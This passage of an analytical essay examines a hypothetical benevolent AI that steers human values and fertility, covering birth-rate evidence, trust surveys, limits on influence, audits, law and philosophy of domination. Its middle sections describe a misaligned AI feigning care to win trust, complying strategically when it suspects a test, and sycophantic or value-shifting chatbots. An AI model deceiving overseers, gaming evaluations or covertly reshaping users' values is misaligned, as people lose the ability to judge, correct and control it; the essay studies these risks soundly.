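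Recent payments in East Asia look less successful, though they are harder to judge. Singapore has paid parents since 2001. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that the country has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026, yet its fertility rate fell from 1.24 a decade ago to 0.87 in 2025. Aris treats this as a test of whether money works, but with no comparison case, we can't tell whether births would have fallen further without the payments.

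In July 2025, China announced a payment of 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three. That year's record low birth rate is weak evidence about the policy's effect, because parents had conceived the babies born in 2025 before the announcement. In South Korea, where parents also receive large payments, fertility has risen for two years in a row. The payments may have helped, and so may weddings that couples had postponed during the pandemic. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick judge that such policies can raise births, usually by a modest amount.

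An AI that ran most of the economy could offer far more than any of these governments. It could also pay people to stay childless, as with Ines's bonus, but many might start families as soon as the payments stopped.

China's one-child policy relied on force instead. Fertility had already fallen from nearly six births per woman in 1970 to under three by 1979, during an often heavy-handed campaign for later marriage and fewer children. From 1980 the state limited most urban couples to one child and enforced the limit with fines, forced abortions and sterilisations. Doctors sterilised about 20 million people in 1983 alone. Many parents still wanted a son, and some aborted or abandoned girls to get one. By the early 2000s, nearly 120 boys were born for every 100 girls.

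China allowed two children from 2016 and three from 2021, but births kept falling, possibly because a generation of only children had come to see one child as normal and because raising a child in a Chinese city had become very expensive. Thailand never limited births and now has a fertility rate of 0.87 children per woman, so China's limit may have made less difference in the long run than its cruelty would suggest. A steering AI that wanted fewer people would gain little from copying it.

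### Phones, AI companions and births

Phones are the closest thing so far to a machine that keeps people company all day. From June 2007 to February 2011, Americans could use an iPhone only on AT&T's network. In *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, Myers and Hooper (2026) used this restriction to estimate the iPhone's effect on births. They compared 914 counties where AT&T's mobile broadband reached more than 90% of people with 1,399 counties where it reached fewer than 10%.

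They estimate that access to the iPhone reduced births by 4.5% to 8.0% among women aged 15 to 19 and by 3.2% to 6.6% among those aged 20 to 24, with smaller effects at older ages. Applied to the whole country, these estimates would explain 33% to 52% of the fall in the general fertility rate (births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44) from 2007 to 2011. Coverage by Verizon and Sprint, which did not sell the iPhone then, had no such effect. ProMarket's *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026), an article by one of the researchers, adds that births in those companies' areas began to fall once they had smartphones too.

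Dowd (2026), in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, is not convinced by Myers and Hooper's study. AT&T built its network where it expected to make money, so the covered counties were much more urban and had a median household income of $74,000, compared with $56,300 in the others. The Great Recession began six months after the iPhone went on sale, and the housing crash hit cities especially hard. Myers and Hooper gave more weight to uncovered counties that resembled the covered ones, but in one of their two methods this left the equivalent of only 77 comparison counties out of 1,399. Dowd suggests checking whether AT&T's coverage also "predicts" foreclosures. If it does, the study has probably measured effects of the recession.

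Dowd also points out that only 12% to 13% of Americans aged 20 to 24 owned an iPhone in 2011. If ownership was no higher than that in the covered counties, and if the phone affected only its owners, their births would have had to fall by roughly a quarter to a half. That is hard to believe, given that the phone's most popular apps included ones as simple as a virtual koi pond. Ownership was probably higher where there was coverage, and one person's phone use can keep two people from meeting, so the real figure could be lower, though it would still be surprisingly large.

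Even if Myers and Hooper are right about the cause, they have not shown how it worked. Surveys suggest that young people were spending less time together and having less sex, but according to the ProMarket article, the researchers can't link those trends to AT&T's coverage county by county. The wider American decline has also been sharpest among teenagers and in unintended births. A teenager who doesn't get pregnant because she stays at home with her phone hasn't changed her mind about children, and may still have them later. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick think that smartphones speed up the decline more than they cause it.

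There is much less evidence about AI companions. In *Counterfeit Connections* (2025), a survey by the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University, about one in five American adults said they had chatted with an AI that played a romantic partner. The survey can't show whether the AI kept anyone from finding a human partner, since people who are already single and lonely have more reason to try an AI one. The randomised trials of AI companions lasted only a few weeks, which is too short to study births.

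A good study would need an accident of timing like AT&T's monopoly, or a company willing to offer an AI companion to randomly chosen users and follow them for a decade. It would have to record whether the users found partners, how many children they wanted and how many they had. If users had fewer children but still wanted as many as everyone else, the companion would have kept them from having children they wanted without changing their values. AI could also raise births by making parenthood less work. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick say that AI could change their whole forecast, but don't say in which direction.

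### Families that stay large

The main obstacle to a gentle disappearance is that some people would keep having children. Collins and Page argue in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019) that this would eventually reverse the decline. UN forecasts assume that fertility in countries with small families settles around a long-term average. But children from large families tend to have slightly larger families themselves, and each generation contains more of them. Collins and Page therefore expect average fertility to rise again and world population to exceed the UN's forecasts.

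The Amish, a Christian group in North America who avoid much modern technology, show how much a difference in birth rates could change the world's population. There are about 400,000 Amish, and their numbers double roughly every 20 years. If that continued while everyone else had 1.4 children per woman, the Amish would outnumber the rest of the world in a little over two centuries.

Arenberg and colleagues (2022) reply in a research note, *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, that for long-term growth, large families must also stay large and enough of the children must follow their parents. Suppose women in a community have six children each and 85% of the children stay. Each woman then adds an average of 5.1 children to the community's next generation, well over twice the replacement rate. If women had three children each and 60% stayed,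 the average would be 1.8, and the community would shrink unless outsiders joined it.

Such a community could still become a larger share of the population if everyone else shrank faster. The fertility threshold in the transmission model concerned only this share. Collins and Page need the stronger result that the group itself keeps growing.

Arenberg and colleagues have some historical support. The Hutterites, another North American religious group, averaged about ten children per woman in the mid-twentieth century and about half that by the century's end. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick find that recent declines have been concentrated among poorer and less educated women, the groups that forecasters expected to keep the average up. They think only very religious societies will probably sustain even 1.8 children per woman. But that forecast is for whole societies, and Collins and Page would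 eventually be proved right if just one small community kept a high birth rate and lost few members. It may be too much to expect every such community to change, even over three centuries.

A steering AI would find these communities especially hard to influence, since those that last often keep outside media away from their children. It could offer their young people an easier life elsewhere, which might draw enough of them away. If that failed, it could take over their schools or limit their births, but that would be force. If the few communities that limit AI in *A gentle apocalypse* had large families, their descendants would inherit an almost empty planet and could repopulate it.

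### Would it be bad if people chose to disappear?

Suppose no community held out, and people everywhere gradually stopped having children. Everyone lived a full and comfortable life, and the AI nursed the last of them. Philosophers disagree about whether anything bad would have happened.

David Benatar thinks human extinction would be an improvement, because being born always harms a person. In his view, the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out, and people who are never born miss nothing. He rejects killing people to bring about extinction but accepts people deciding not to have children. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has imagined a benevolent superintelligence that reaches a similar conclusion and acts on it out of compassion. The usual objection to Benatar's argument is that it implausibly implies that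 a very happy life with one pinprick in it would be better not started. Most people are also glad to have been born.

Others think that extinction would be a great loss even if it came peacefully. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". For utilitarians like him, the loss is all the happiness that future people would have had. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could still live if humanity lasted another ten million years. Samuel Scheffler stresses a loss that doesn't depend on such numbers. People who value singing, friendship or jokes want them to continue, and all of these would end with the last person.

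Some philosophers who take this view would count machines as humanity's descendants if the machines mattered morally as much as people do. They might then agree with *A gentle apocalypse* that humanity lives on in the AI it leaves behind, although an AI could store every recorded song and joke without enjoying any of them.

A third group thinks that extinction is only as bad as the way it happens. Jan Narveson, for example, concluded that we have no duty to keep humanity going, because people who never exist can't be deprived of anything. On this view, a war that killed everyone would be a catastrophe because of the suffering and the lives cut short, but everyone freely choosing to be childless would not be wrong. A caring AI would remove one obvious harm of such an extinction by looking after the last generation in old age. But it might not prevent a loss of purpose. Scheffler argues that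 many of the things people do, such as cancer research, would seem pointless if they knew that nobody would come after them.

This view also depends heavily on what "freely" means. If Ines decided against children because of an accurate diagnosis, the choice was hers. But she might choose the same just as gladly if the AI had changed her standards first, and we could not tell from Narveson's argument whether that choice was free.

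## Public acceptance, and how an AI's benevolence could be checked

The argument's fourth claim requires only that people accept the changes a steering AI makes, or at least do not stop them. It can hold even if Ines did not choose freely. No society has lived under such an AI, so the closest evidence comes from surveys about trusting AI and letting it make decisions.

### Trust in chatbots and in officials

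The Collective Intelligence Project regularly surveys about a thousand people across some 70 countries. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, but the wording looks like a mistake. Project Liberty's newsletter *Who do you trust more* (2025) describes the same 58% as people who trust their chatbot to act in their best interests, and gives 28% for elected officials. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* mentions a gap of 30, which fits the newsletter's version. If the newsletter is right, these were two separate questions, and someone who trusts both may still trust the official more.

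The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports lower figures, pooled from three rounds in 2025. Half of the participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interest, and 38% trusted AI to make better decisions for them than government representatives. Even so, the project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* lists only family doctors and public research institutions as more trusted than chatbots. About 34% of people trusted AI companies, far fewer than trusted chatbots.

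A chatbot can also become more trusted than officials because trust in officials is falling. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Americans with high trust in federal health care information dropped from 26% to 16% in two years.

Trusting an AI is different from wanting it to govern. The Collective Intelligence Project asked about this in its ninth round. Three American surveys asked related questions: Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025), Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, and a YouGov poll (2026).

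| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project | 1,103 people in 69 countries, recruited online, 67% of them under 35 | How would you most like community decisions handled? | 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them, 8.4% a human deciding for them, and 49.7% an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide |
| Rasmussen Reports | 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39, autumn 2025 | Should most human lawmakers lose power to an advanced AI that controls most policy decisions? | 41% in favour, 49% against |
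| Rutgers | 5,154 US adults, July to August 2026 | Should AI make the final call, unsupervised, on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority? | Fewer than 10% in favour |
| YouGov | 1,099 US adult citizens, spring 2026 | How much do you trust AI to make ethical decisions? | 23% a great deal or a fair amount, 64% not much or not at all |

The 41% figure stands out. The voters were young, and the Heartland Institute, which paid for the survey and considers the trend dangerous, had some interest in an alarming result. The wording may also have mattered. One question proposed giving an AI control of the world's largest militaries expressly to reduce deaths in war, and 35% agreed. In the ninth-round survey, half of respondents chose an AI that would help without making decisions.

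Doubts about AI's competence do not explain the reluctance. In the same survey, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives, but 65.8% said it should never set the rules everyone lives under, even if it decides more accurately than people. One widely endorsed reason was that humans should decide because they are the ones affected.

Voters have been even less supportive when an AI has run for office. NBC Washington reported that 51% of Europeans in a 2021 survey favoured giving some parliamentary seats to an AI. However, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) lists AI candidates in New Zealand, Russia, Denmark and Japan that drew press coverage but few votes. In Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, support for an "AI mayor" fell after its first campaign, and it received only 516 votes in 2022.

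Opinions on AI can also change quickly. The Rutgers researchers found that the share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in August 2026, while among Republicans it rose from 45% to 56%. Both parties had access to the same systems, so these changes probably had more to do with politics than with anything the AI did. An AI that relied on public confidence for a century would have to survive many such reversals.

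But people can accept an AI without voting for it. In the Rutgers survey, 72% of Americans had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 31% of workers said their job required it. Almost half of daily users were worried about AI. This supports the weaker form of the fourth claim, that people do not stop the changes. None of the questions above were about having one's values changed, and a steering AI that shaped values through daily use would not need a vote to do so.

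People are most resistant when children are involved, and the third claim depends on children. In the 2025 index, 87.4% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on AI, and 73.1% wanted adults to discourage attachment. Yet more than 80% thought AI was valuable for education, and parents were more likely than other adults to use AI companions themselves (54.5% compared with 42.2%).

### How much kind conduct proves

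People who accepted an AI would probably point to how well it had treated them. Suppose the AI caring for Josef is equally likely to be benevolent or to be misaligned and patient, and that it looks after him well for a year. A benevolent AI would do so with a probability of 0.95, allowing for the odd blunder. A misaligned AI that needed people's trust would do so with a probability of 0.90. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the AI is benevolent is now

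*(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90)*,

or about 51%. A year of excellent care has raised confidence by little more than one percentage point, because both kinds of AI would have provided it.

An AI that is pretending this year will almost certainly pretend next year, so once Josef has seen one good year, he should expect another whichever kind of AI he has. The good years are therefore not independent evidence, and the twentieth adds almost nothing. If they were independent, 21 of them would raise confidence above 75%.

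A bad year would be stronger evidence. With the same figures, a benevolent AI has a 5% chance of a bad year and a misaligned one has a 10% chance, so confidence that the AI is benevolent would drop from 50% to 33%. A patient AI would therefore have a strong reason to avoid bad years.

### Accepting correction at a real cost

Stronger evidence has to come from conduct that a misaligned AI would find hard to imitate. If a benevolent AI has a 90% chance of acting a certain way and a misaligned AI has a 30% chance, seeing that conduct raises confidence that the AI is benevolent from 50% to 75%.

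Suppose Josef's town council orders the AI to hand evening care back to human carers and delete what it has learned about the residents. The AI complies at once, although this ends most of its influence in the town. Its compliance could be evidence of benevolence, provided that the AI was able to refuse, that losing influence mattered to its real aims, and that it believed the order was genuine. Developers have found that AI models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and an AI that suspected a test would comply whatever its aims were.

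A misaligned AI might accept even a genuine loss for the sake of a later gain. If it plans over a century, it could give up one town to keep a country's trust, knowing that refusal would expose it. The probability that it would comply might then be 0.80 instead of 0.30, and its compliance would raise confidence in its benevolence only to about 53%. The result also depends on the initial estimate. Someone who thought there was only a 10% chance that the AI was benevolent should raise that to 25% using the more favourable figure of 0.30, and would still have good reason to worry.

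Compliance also doesn't show whether an AI is kind or only obedient. An AI that served a few rulers would accept their corrections while keeping everyone else docile. Compliance with the council's order is better evidence because the order comes from the people affected, but an AI could obey them completely without caring about their welfare.

This may matter less to the town than it seems. If its corrections work, the town can correct the AI again when something goes wrong, without having settled what the AI wants. A town that gave up this power because it was convinced the AI was benevolent would be much worse off if that judgment were wrong.

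### When people approve of influence that harms them

Research on real and experimental conversations shows that people often approve of an AI that is leading them astray, so Josef's own verdict may not be a better guide than a probability calculation.

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. They used Claude models to rate each conversation, from none to severe, for its potential to disempower the user in three ways:

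- Reality distortion: the AI could leave the user with false beliefs, for instance by confirming that the government is plotting against him.
- Value judgment distortion: the user hands moral verdicts to the AI, and may say that he trusts only its ethical guidance.
- Action distortion: the user lets the AI make decisions that ought to express his own values, such as what to write to his wife.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, than in those about software, at under 1%. About one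 conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user.

*Who's in Charge?* also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. Most still held the beliefs. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending an AI-drafted message that they later regretted. The researchers detected no case in which the AI had distorted a user's value judgments.

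That is the category closest to value shaping, so the result is somewhat reassuring, but the method could detect a distorted judgment only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation. The ratings were also approximate. The researchers report that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, on a scale of only four levels.

Conversations with disempowering potential, which users rated better than average, also grew as a share of rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why. The models had changed, but the people who left ratings and what they were willing to confide may have changed too.

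Experiments can show effects of flattery that ratings alone can't. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI. People given flattering answers became surer they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

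*ELEPHANT*, a related study by Cheng and colleagues, presented models with the same moral conflicts from each side. In 48% of cases, the models endorsed whichever side was asking. An AI like this teaches no consistent values, so it would be a poor tool for leading a whole society in one direction. It would be better at making people more certain of the views they already have. In the 2025 index, 44.5% of people said they felt more certain of their beliefs after using AI, and only 4.8% felt less certain.

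### A change that hides itself

In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) argues that approval fails as a safeguard because people judge their culture by preferences that the culture itself has given them. People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting. But if AI changes their preferences, they experience it as wanting something new, and may never feel the loss that would make them resist. Sahoo concludes that elections, boycotts and public consultations are not enough, because they work only if people see that something is wrong, and that societies would need to set limits before the change began.

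The argument is persuasive about a single person who has nobody to compare himself with, but whole societies change less evenly. Grandparents remember how things were, some communities keep to the old ways, and exiles write books. Sahoo's own small-scale example is the Bing chatbot's Sydney personality, but newspapers around the world reported on it within days.

Sahoo defines memetic capture as a process in which AI displaces people from making and judging their own culture, and in which they can no longer recognise this. This definition also makes surveys hard to interpret, because people who complain by definition haven't been captured yet, while people who are content may be content because they have been. If both answers fit a claim that people have been captured, no survey result could count against it.

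Researchers could test a weaker claim, that people whose values an AI has changed tend not to notice. They could ask people to record their values and how they would feel about various changes to them, then seal the answers. They would give a random half an AI companion and return after ten years. If the claim is right, people in the AI group would underestimate how much their values had changed, and by more than the other group. The researchers could then show participants their sealed answers and see whether they were dismayed or merely amused by how they used to think.

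Older research suggests that part of this would be confirmed. Goethals and Reckman (1973) had American high-school students discuss bussing pupils to integrate schools, with a well-prepared student steering the conversation. Many changed their minds and then remembered their original opinions as close to their new ones. No AI was involved, so forgetting one's earlier views seems to be an ordinary part of persuasion. This finding makes Sahoo's concern more plausible, but it also means that unnoticed change does not by itself indicate anything sinister.

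The test would be harder to run on Ines's nieces because they would have no earlier values to record. Researchers could compare them only with children raised elsewhere. No experiment could settle whether the new values were worse, since outside influences would also have shaped the standards of the people judging the results.

### Limits on influence

If people can't be relied on to notice a change, someone could measure it. Kanwal and Tran express their limit on how far and how fast an AI may change a person as a formula. At each time *t*, the gap *Δ(t)* is the distance between the preferences she is expected to have with the AI and those she would be expected to have under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention. An AI may act only if the sum of all the gaps stays within a budget *B* and no single gap exceeds a cap *δ*.

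Suppose Ines's preference for company over calm is 70 out of 100, and would stay there without the AI. If the AI lowers it by one point a year, the yearly gaps from 70 are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, which use up 55 points of the budget over ten years. Keeping her at 60 would then use up another 10 points every year. How much of the budget the AI uses therefore depends on how long it keeps her away from the baseline as well as how far it has moved her.

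Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap instead. With a cap of 10, the AI could move Ines ten points overnight. A speed limit would restrict how much the gap can grow from one step to the next.

Another problem is that the formula compares expected preferences. If an AI were equally likely to push Ines 20 points towards calm or 20 points towards company, her expected preference would stay at 70 and the measured gap would be zero. An AI could polarise a whole town this way without using any of its budget.

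Neither rule is designed to work across generations. If each generation gets a new budget and takes its parents' final values as its baseline, an AI that moved people 10 points per generation could move a family 50 points in five generations. Keeping the original baseline would prevent this, but it brings back the problem of working out what people would have valued without the AI. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the budget, the cap and the measure of distance for others to choose. Preferences also have to be inferred from behaviour and speech, and an AI that did this itself could report any gap.

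### An index of human influence

Sahoo would measure the culture instead of the person. The proposed Cultural Human Influence Index is a weighted average of four scores:

- Production: the share of widely consumed culture that people mainly created, weighted by how much attention each work gets.
- Selection: the share of decisions about what to distribute or recommend that people made.
- Participation: how much of their cultural and social life people share with each other, and how much with AI.
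- Diversity: how varied the AI's output is in language, style and values, compared with what people produced by themselves.

With equal weights and scores of 60, 30, 70 and 80, the index would be 60. If companions then replaced many friendships and participation fell from 70 to 50, the index would fall only to 55. Sahoo partly deals with this by watching each score separately. If any score fell by more than a set number of points within 12 months, it would trigger a review in which the companies running the AI would bear the burden of proof.

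An AI that acted slowly could stay below the trigger. If a review required a fall of five points in a year, participation could fall by four points a year, from 70 to 30 in ten years, without a review. A second trigger, based on the total fall since a fixed date, would detect this.

A more basic limitation is that the index measures who makes and spreads culture but not what people value. A human novelist who learned her standards from an AI tutor would count fully towards the production score. In the scenario's third generation, every teacher, priest and songwriter might be human and still pass on what the AI had taught them.

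Sahoo proposes that citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot and including minority communities, set the thresholds and issue binding rules. New kinds of cultural AI would need permission before release. This is sensible if the assemblies meet before the AI has shaped their members' standards.

### Comparison groups, audits and the right to leave

People living without the AI would provide the comparison that an index lacks. A government could introduce the AI in some districts ten years before others, choosing the early districts at random. Researchers could then separate its effects from everything else that changed in those years, as they did with China's textbooks. Communities that refuse the AI are less useful for comparison, since they probably differed from their neighbours to begin with.

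These groups could also observe their neighbours and react to them, which no instrument can do. If people in the districts without AI found the others oddly passive, that would be a warning from people who still held the old standards. The neighbours might find them quarrelsome and sad, and neither view would settle whether the AI was benevolent, but the question would remain open. The districts without AI would need to be large enough to keep their own schools and employers, and they would come under pressure to join if the AI made everyone else richer.

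Outside auditors could check what users and neighbours can't see, including the objective the AI is trained on and how it treats different people. They could pose as lonely or gullible users, since an average across all users may hide what happens to a few. *Who's in Charge?* was partly a company's study of its own product, but the researchers published their rating instructions. Auditors could therefore apply the same method to other chatbots if companies gave them access.

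Sahoo would also have auditors examine how a model internally represents different cultures before it is released. In principle this is the most promising kind of check, because two AIs that behave identically may still work differently inside. But no one can yet reliably determine a model's aims from its internal workings. Auditors would also not be independent if they depended on the same AI for their income or for the tools they used to examine it.

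The right to leave protects people even when every measurement fails. Sahoo would let communities opt out of rules that conflict with their values, and individuals need a similar right to stop using a system. To use that right, Josef would need other carers, a way to take his medical records with him, and an income that didn't stop when he left.

If few people left, that would still be weak evidence that all was well. Amish teenagers may decline baptism and leave, yet most stay, partly because leaving can mean losing their family and the only life they know how to live. An AI that had become someone's closest companion could make them reluctant to leave for much the same reason, even if they were free to go.

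### What the law covers

The laws closest to this problem restrict manipulation and emotional dependence. They do not limit how far an AI may change a population's values.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the AI appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It covers systems that have this effect as well as those built to have it, and the Act's preamble includes harms that accumulate over time. A separate ban protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. But Ines would struggle to bring a case, because the AI told her nothing false, she could not point to a single decision it had distorted, and she would testify that she was happier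 than before.

China's rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post. To limit dependence, the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 barred companies from designing products to replace social contact, control users psychologically or make them addicted. It also required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Training data had to conform to "core socialist values", so the draft would have restricted how companies could shape users while requiring them to favour values chosen by the state.

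California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who mention suicide. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted the unpredictable rewards that keep people coming back, but legislators removed that restriction. Most of what remains would do little for Josef, who already knows that his carer is an AI.

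AI developers' own rules address this kind of influence more directly. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should not encourage reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection, or influence people in ways that bypass their reason. OpenAI's Model Spec says its models should avoid flattery and support users' connections with other people. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it monitors that September. Companies can change these rules at any time, and outsiders have few ways to check whether a model follows them over years of conversation with the same person.

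*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in an experiment in seven countries, including China, India and the United States, that people generally favoured public governance of AI over industry self-regulation. However, in a poll of 2,064 adults reported in CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), two-thirds thought that government policy would certainly or probably fail to ensure appropriate use.

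## Whether value shaping by a benevolent AI would be wrong

Suppose every check succeeded and people knew that the steering AI meant well. Suppose it was also competent enough to give them long, safe lives that they were glad to have. Critics could not then defend the argument's fifth claim, that the outcome would be bad, by pointing to cruelty or neglect. They would have to object to the AI's power, to the way people became content, or to what the AI did to descendants who never had a say.

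### The pets of kind owners

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined computers taking control and said, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, has said he would welcome this. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) argues that being kept as pets would be a disaster even if our owners were as kind as possible.

Sparrow draws on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that defines freedom as having no master. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who has done most to revive it, says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary in this sense if the people affected do not control it, even if they can predict it. *Digital Domination* (2025) notes that freedom on this view takes more than going through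 life unimpeded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so suffers less and less interference. He is better off, but it would be strange to say that he is becoming freer.

Interference need not be domination if the person affected controls its terms. In one of Pettit's examples, a woman gives a friend the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. When he refuses her at midnight, he is following her instructions. Similarly, if Ines asked the AI to help her become calmer, on terms she could cancel, it would shape her values without dominating her. An AI that nobody could stop, however, would dominate her even if it left her values alone, so the republican objection is to unaccountable AI rather than to value shaping itself.

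Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only for people's good would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. An AI that carried out people's decisions, as a civil service does, could escape the objection only if people could also stop it when they disagreed, and writers on superintelligence generally assume that they couldn't. In his view, even an AI certain never to want to harm people would dominate them, because it could harm them if it did want to. Only an AI unable to act against their interests would leave them free. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build one, and its fixed idea of their interests might be wrong.

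### Could domination be worth accepting?

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) restates Sparrow's case as three premises. If all three are true, we should not want a friendly super-intelligent AI to exist.

| Premise | Luck's reply |
|---|---|
| We should want to be free | Only up to a point |
| If so, we should not want anything to dominate us | This seems to follow from Pettit's definition of freedom |
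| If so, we should not want a friendly super-AI to exist | If this is true, we should not want God to exist either |

The comparison with God is meant to trouble anyone who would be glad to learn that a perfectly good and all-powerful God existed. Such a God could interfere in people's choices at will, and nobody could remove him. Luck finds that each of Sparrow's reasons for thinking that a friendly AI would dominate people also applies to God. Believers who like the idea of God must therefore reject one of the premises.

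Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be free without limit. He imagines people who grow so decadent on AI-made technology that they decide to attack every civilisation that might one day threaten their luxuries. Their AI stops the war only if it can act against their interests. An AI with that power dominates people, but it leads to a better future. Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally" free, or as free as possible under a power that would interfere only when that was right. He adds that parents dominate their young children, and cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that removing this power entirely would deprive children of care and intimacy.

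Sparrow and Luck agree that the AI would dominate people. They disagree about the premise that we should want to be free, and who is right depends on how strongly that premise is read. If it means that freedom outweighs everything else, Luck's war is a good counterexample, and Sparrow himself allows that people might, in some circumstances, have to agree to become an AI's pets. If it means only that freedom is worth a great deal, the war does not refute it, and Sparrow has given a strong but not conclusive reason against building such an AI.

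The weaker reading still counts against value shaping. In Luck's story, the AI stops people from killing others and does not remake them for their own good. Someone could accept a power to prevent a massacre and still object to an AI using the same power to make Ines calmer. The comparison with parents also gives Luck less support than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that children's rights were an improvement because they reduced parents' arbitrary power, even though abolishing that power altogether might destroy family life. Parents' control also ends as their children grow up, while an AI could keep steering people indefinitely.

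Luck is not confident that a friendly super-AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate people. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) reply in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”* that the idea of being "rightly dominated" is highly problematic if we understand how the AI works, and even more so if we don't.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains why the usual remedies for domination might fail. Republican theorists normally propose reforming institutions, as legislators occasionally do when they rewrite a central bank's mandate. But if the domination comes from the gap in ability between people and the AI, institutional reform can't remove it. A legal power to override the AI does little good if nobody can tell when to use it. Elected bodies might also hand over one task after another, each by a proper vote, because the AI did it better. The paper considers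 a single AI, and allows that several AIs with different objectives might check one another.

Value shaping would make this worse. Pettit holds that power is compatible with freedom if people can effectively contest it, but people taught from childhood to prize calm might have the right to contest it and see no reason to do so. They might also pass his "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow notes that the test can detect domination only if people understand their relationships accurately. Ines's great-grandniece might look into the AI's camera without fear and still be wrong about her position.

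### The fox and the grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) explains why the great-grandniece's contentment might not settle the matter, even if a defender of the AI says it should. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If somebody else eats them, a count of satisfied wants will show no loss to the fox. Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the measure of a just society if those wants have shrunk to fit what people can get. He contrasted the fox, whose preference changes without his noticing, with someone who deliberately trains herself to want what she can have.

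Martha Nussbaum took up the problem in *Women and Human Development* (2000), using cases from India. Jayamma had carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. Only men moved on to the better-paid work of moulding the bricks, but she did not complain. In a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, women without clean water did not consider their conditions unhealthy until a government programme brought them together to talk. They became less satisfied, but their prospects improved as they began asking officials for clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

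Nussbaum concluded that contentment cannot justify conditions in which people lack the essentials of a human life. Her list of essentials includes health, physical safety, attachments to other people and political participation.

Dismissing people's preferences as adaptations to their circumstances risks overriding what they say they want. Isaiah Berlin accepted that forcing someone to do something for her own good might occasionally benefit her, but he objected to the claim that she is not really being forced, because her "true" self agrees. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has pointed out that many disabled people describe their lives as good, and that others too readily dismiss this as adaptation. An AI that steers people's values could use the idea of adaptation as easily as the AI's critics could. It might tell Ines that her original wish for a child was only an adaptation to a world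 that had offered women little else.

So if we suspect that someone's preference is adaptive, we have a reason to widen her options and ask again, not to overrule her. The women in Andhra Pradesh had information and company, and they came to want clean water without anyone forcing them.

People under a benevolent AI would have clean water and would not be underpaid. If Ines could easily have a child or find good company, her preference for calm would not be sour grapes, because she could have the alternatives. But under an unaccountable AI, no one can have a say over the AI itself. If people have stopped wanting a say because they can't have one, their contentment is sour grapes and does not justify denying them that say.

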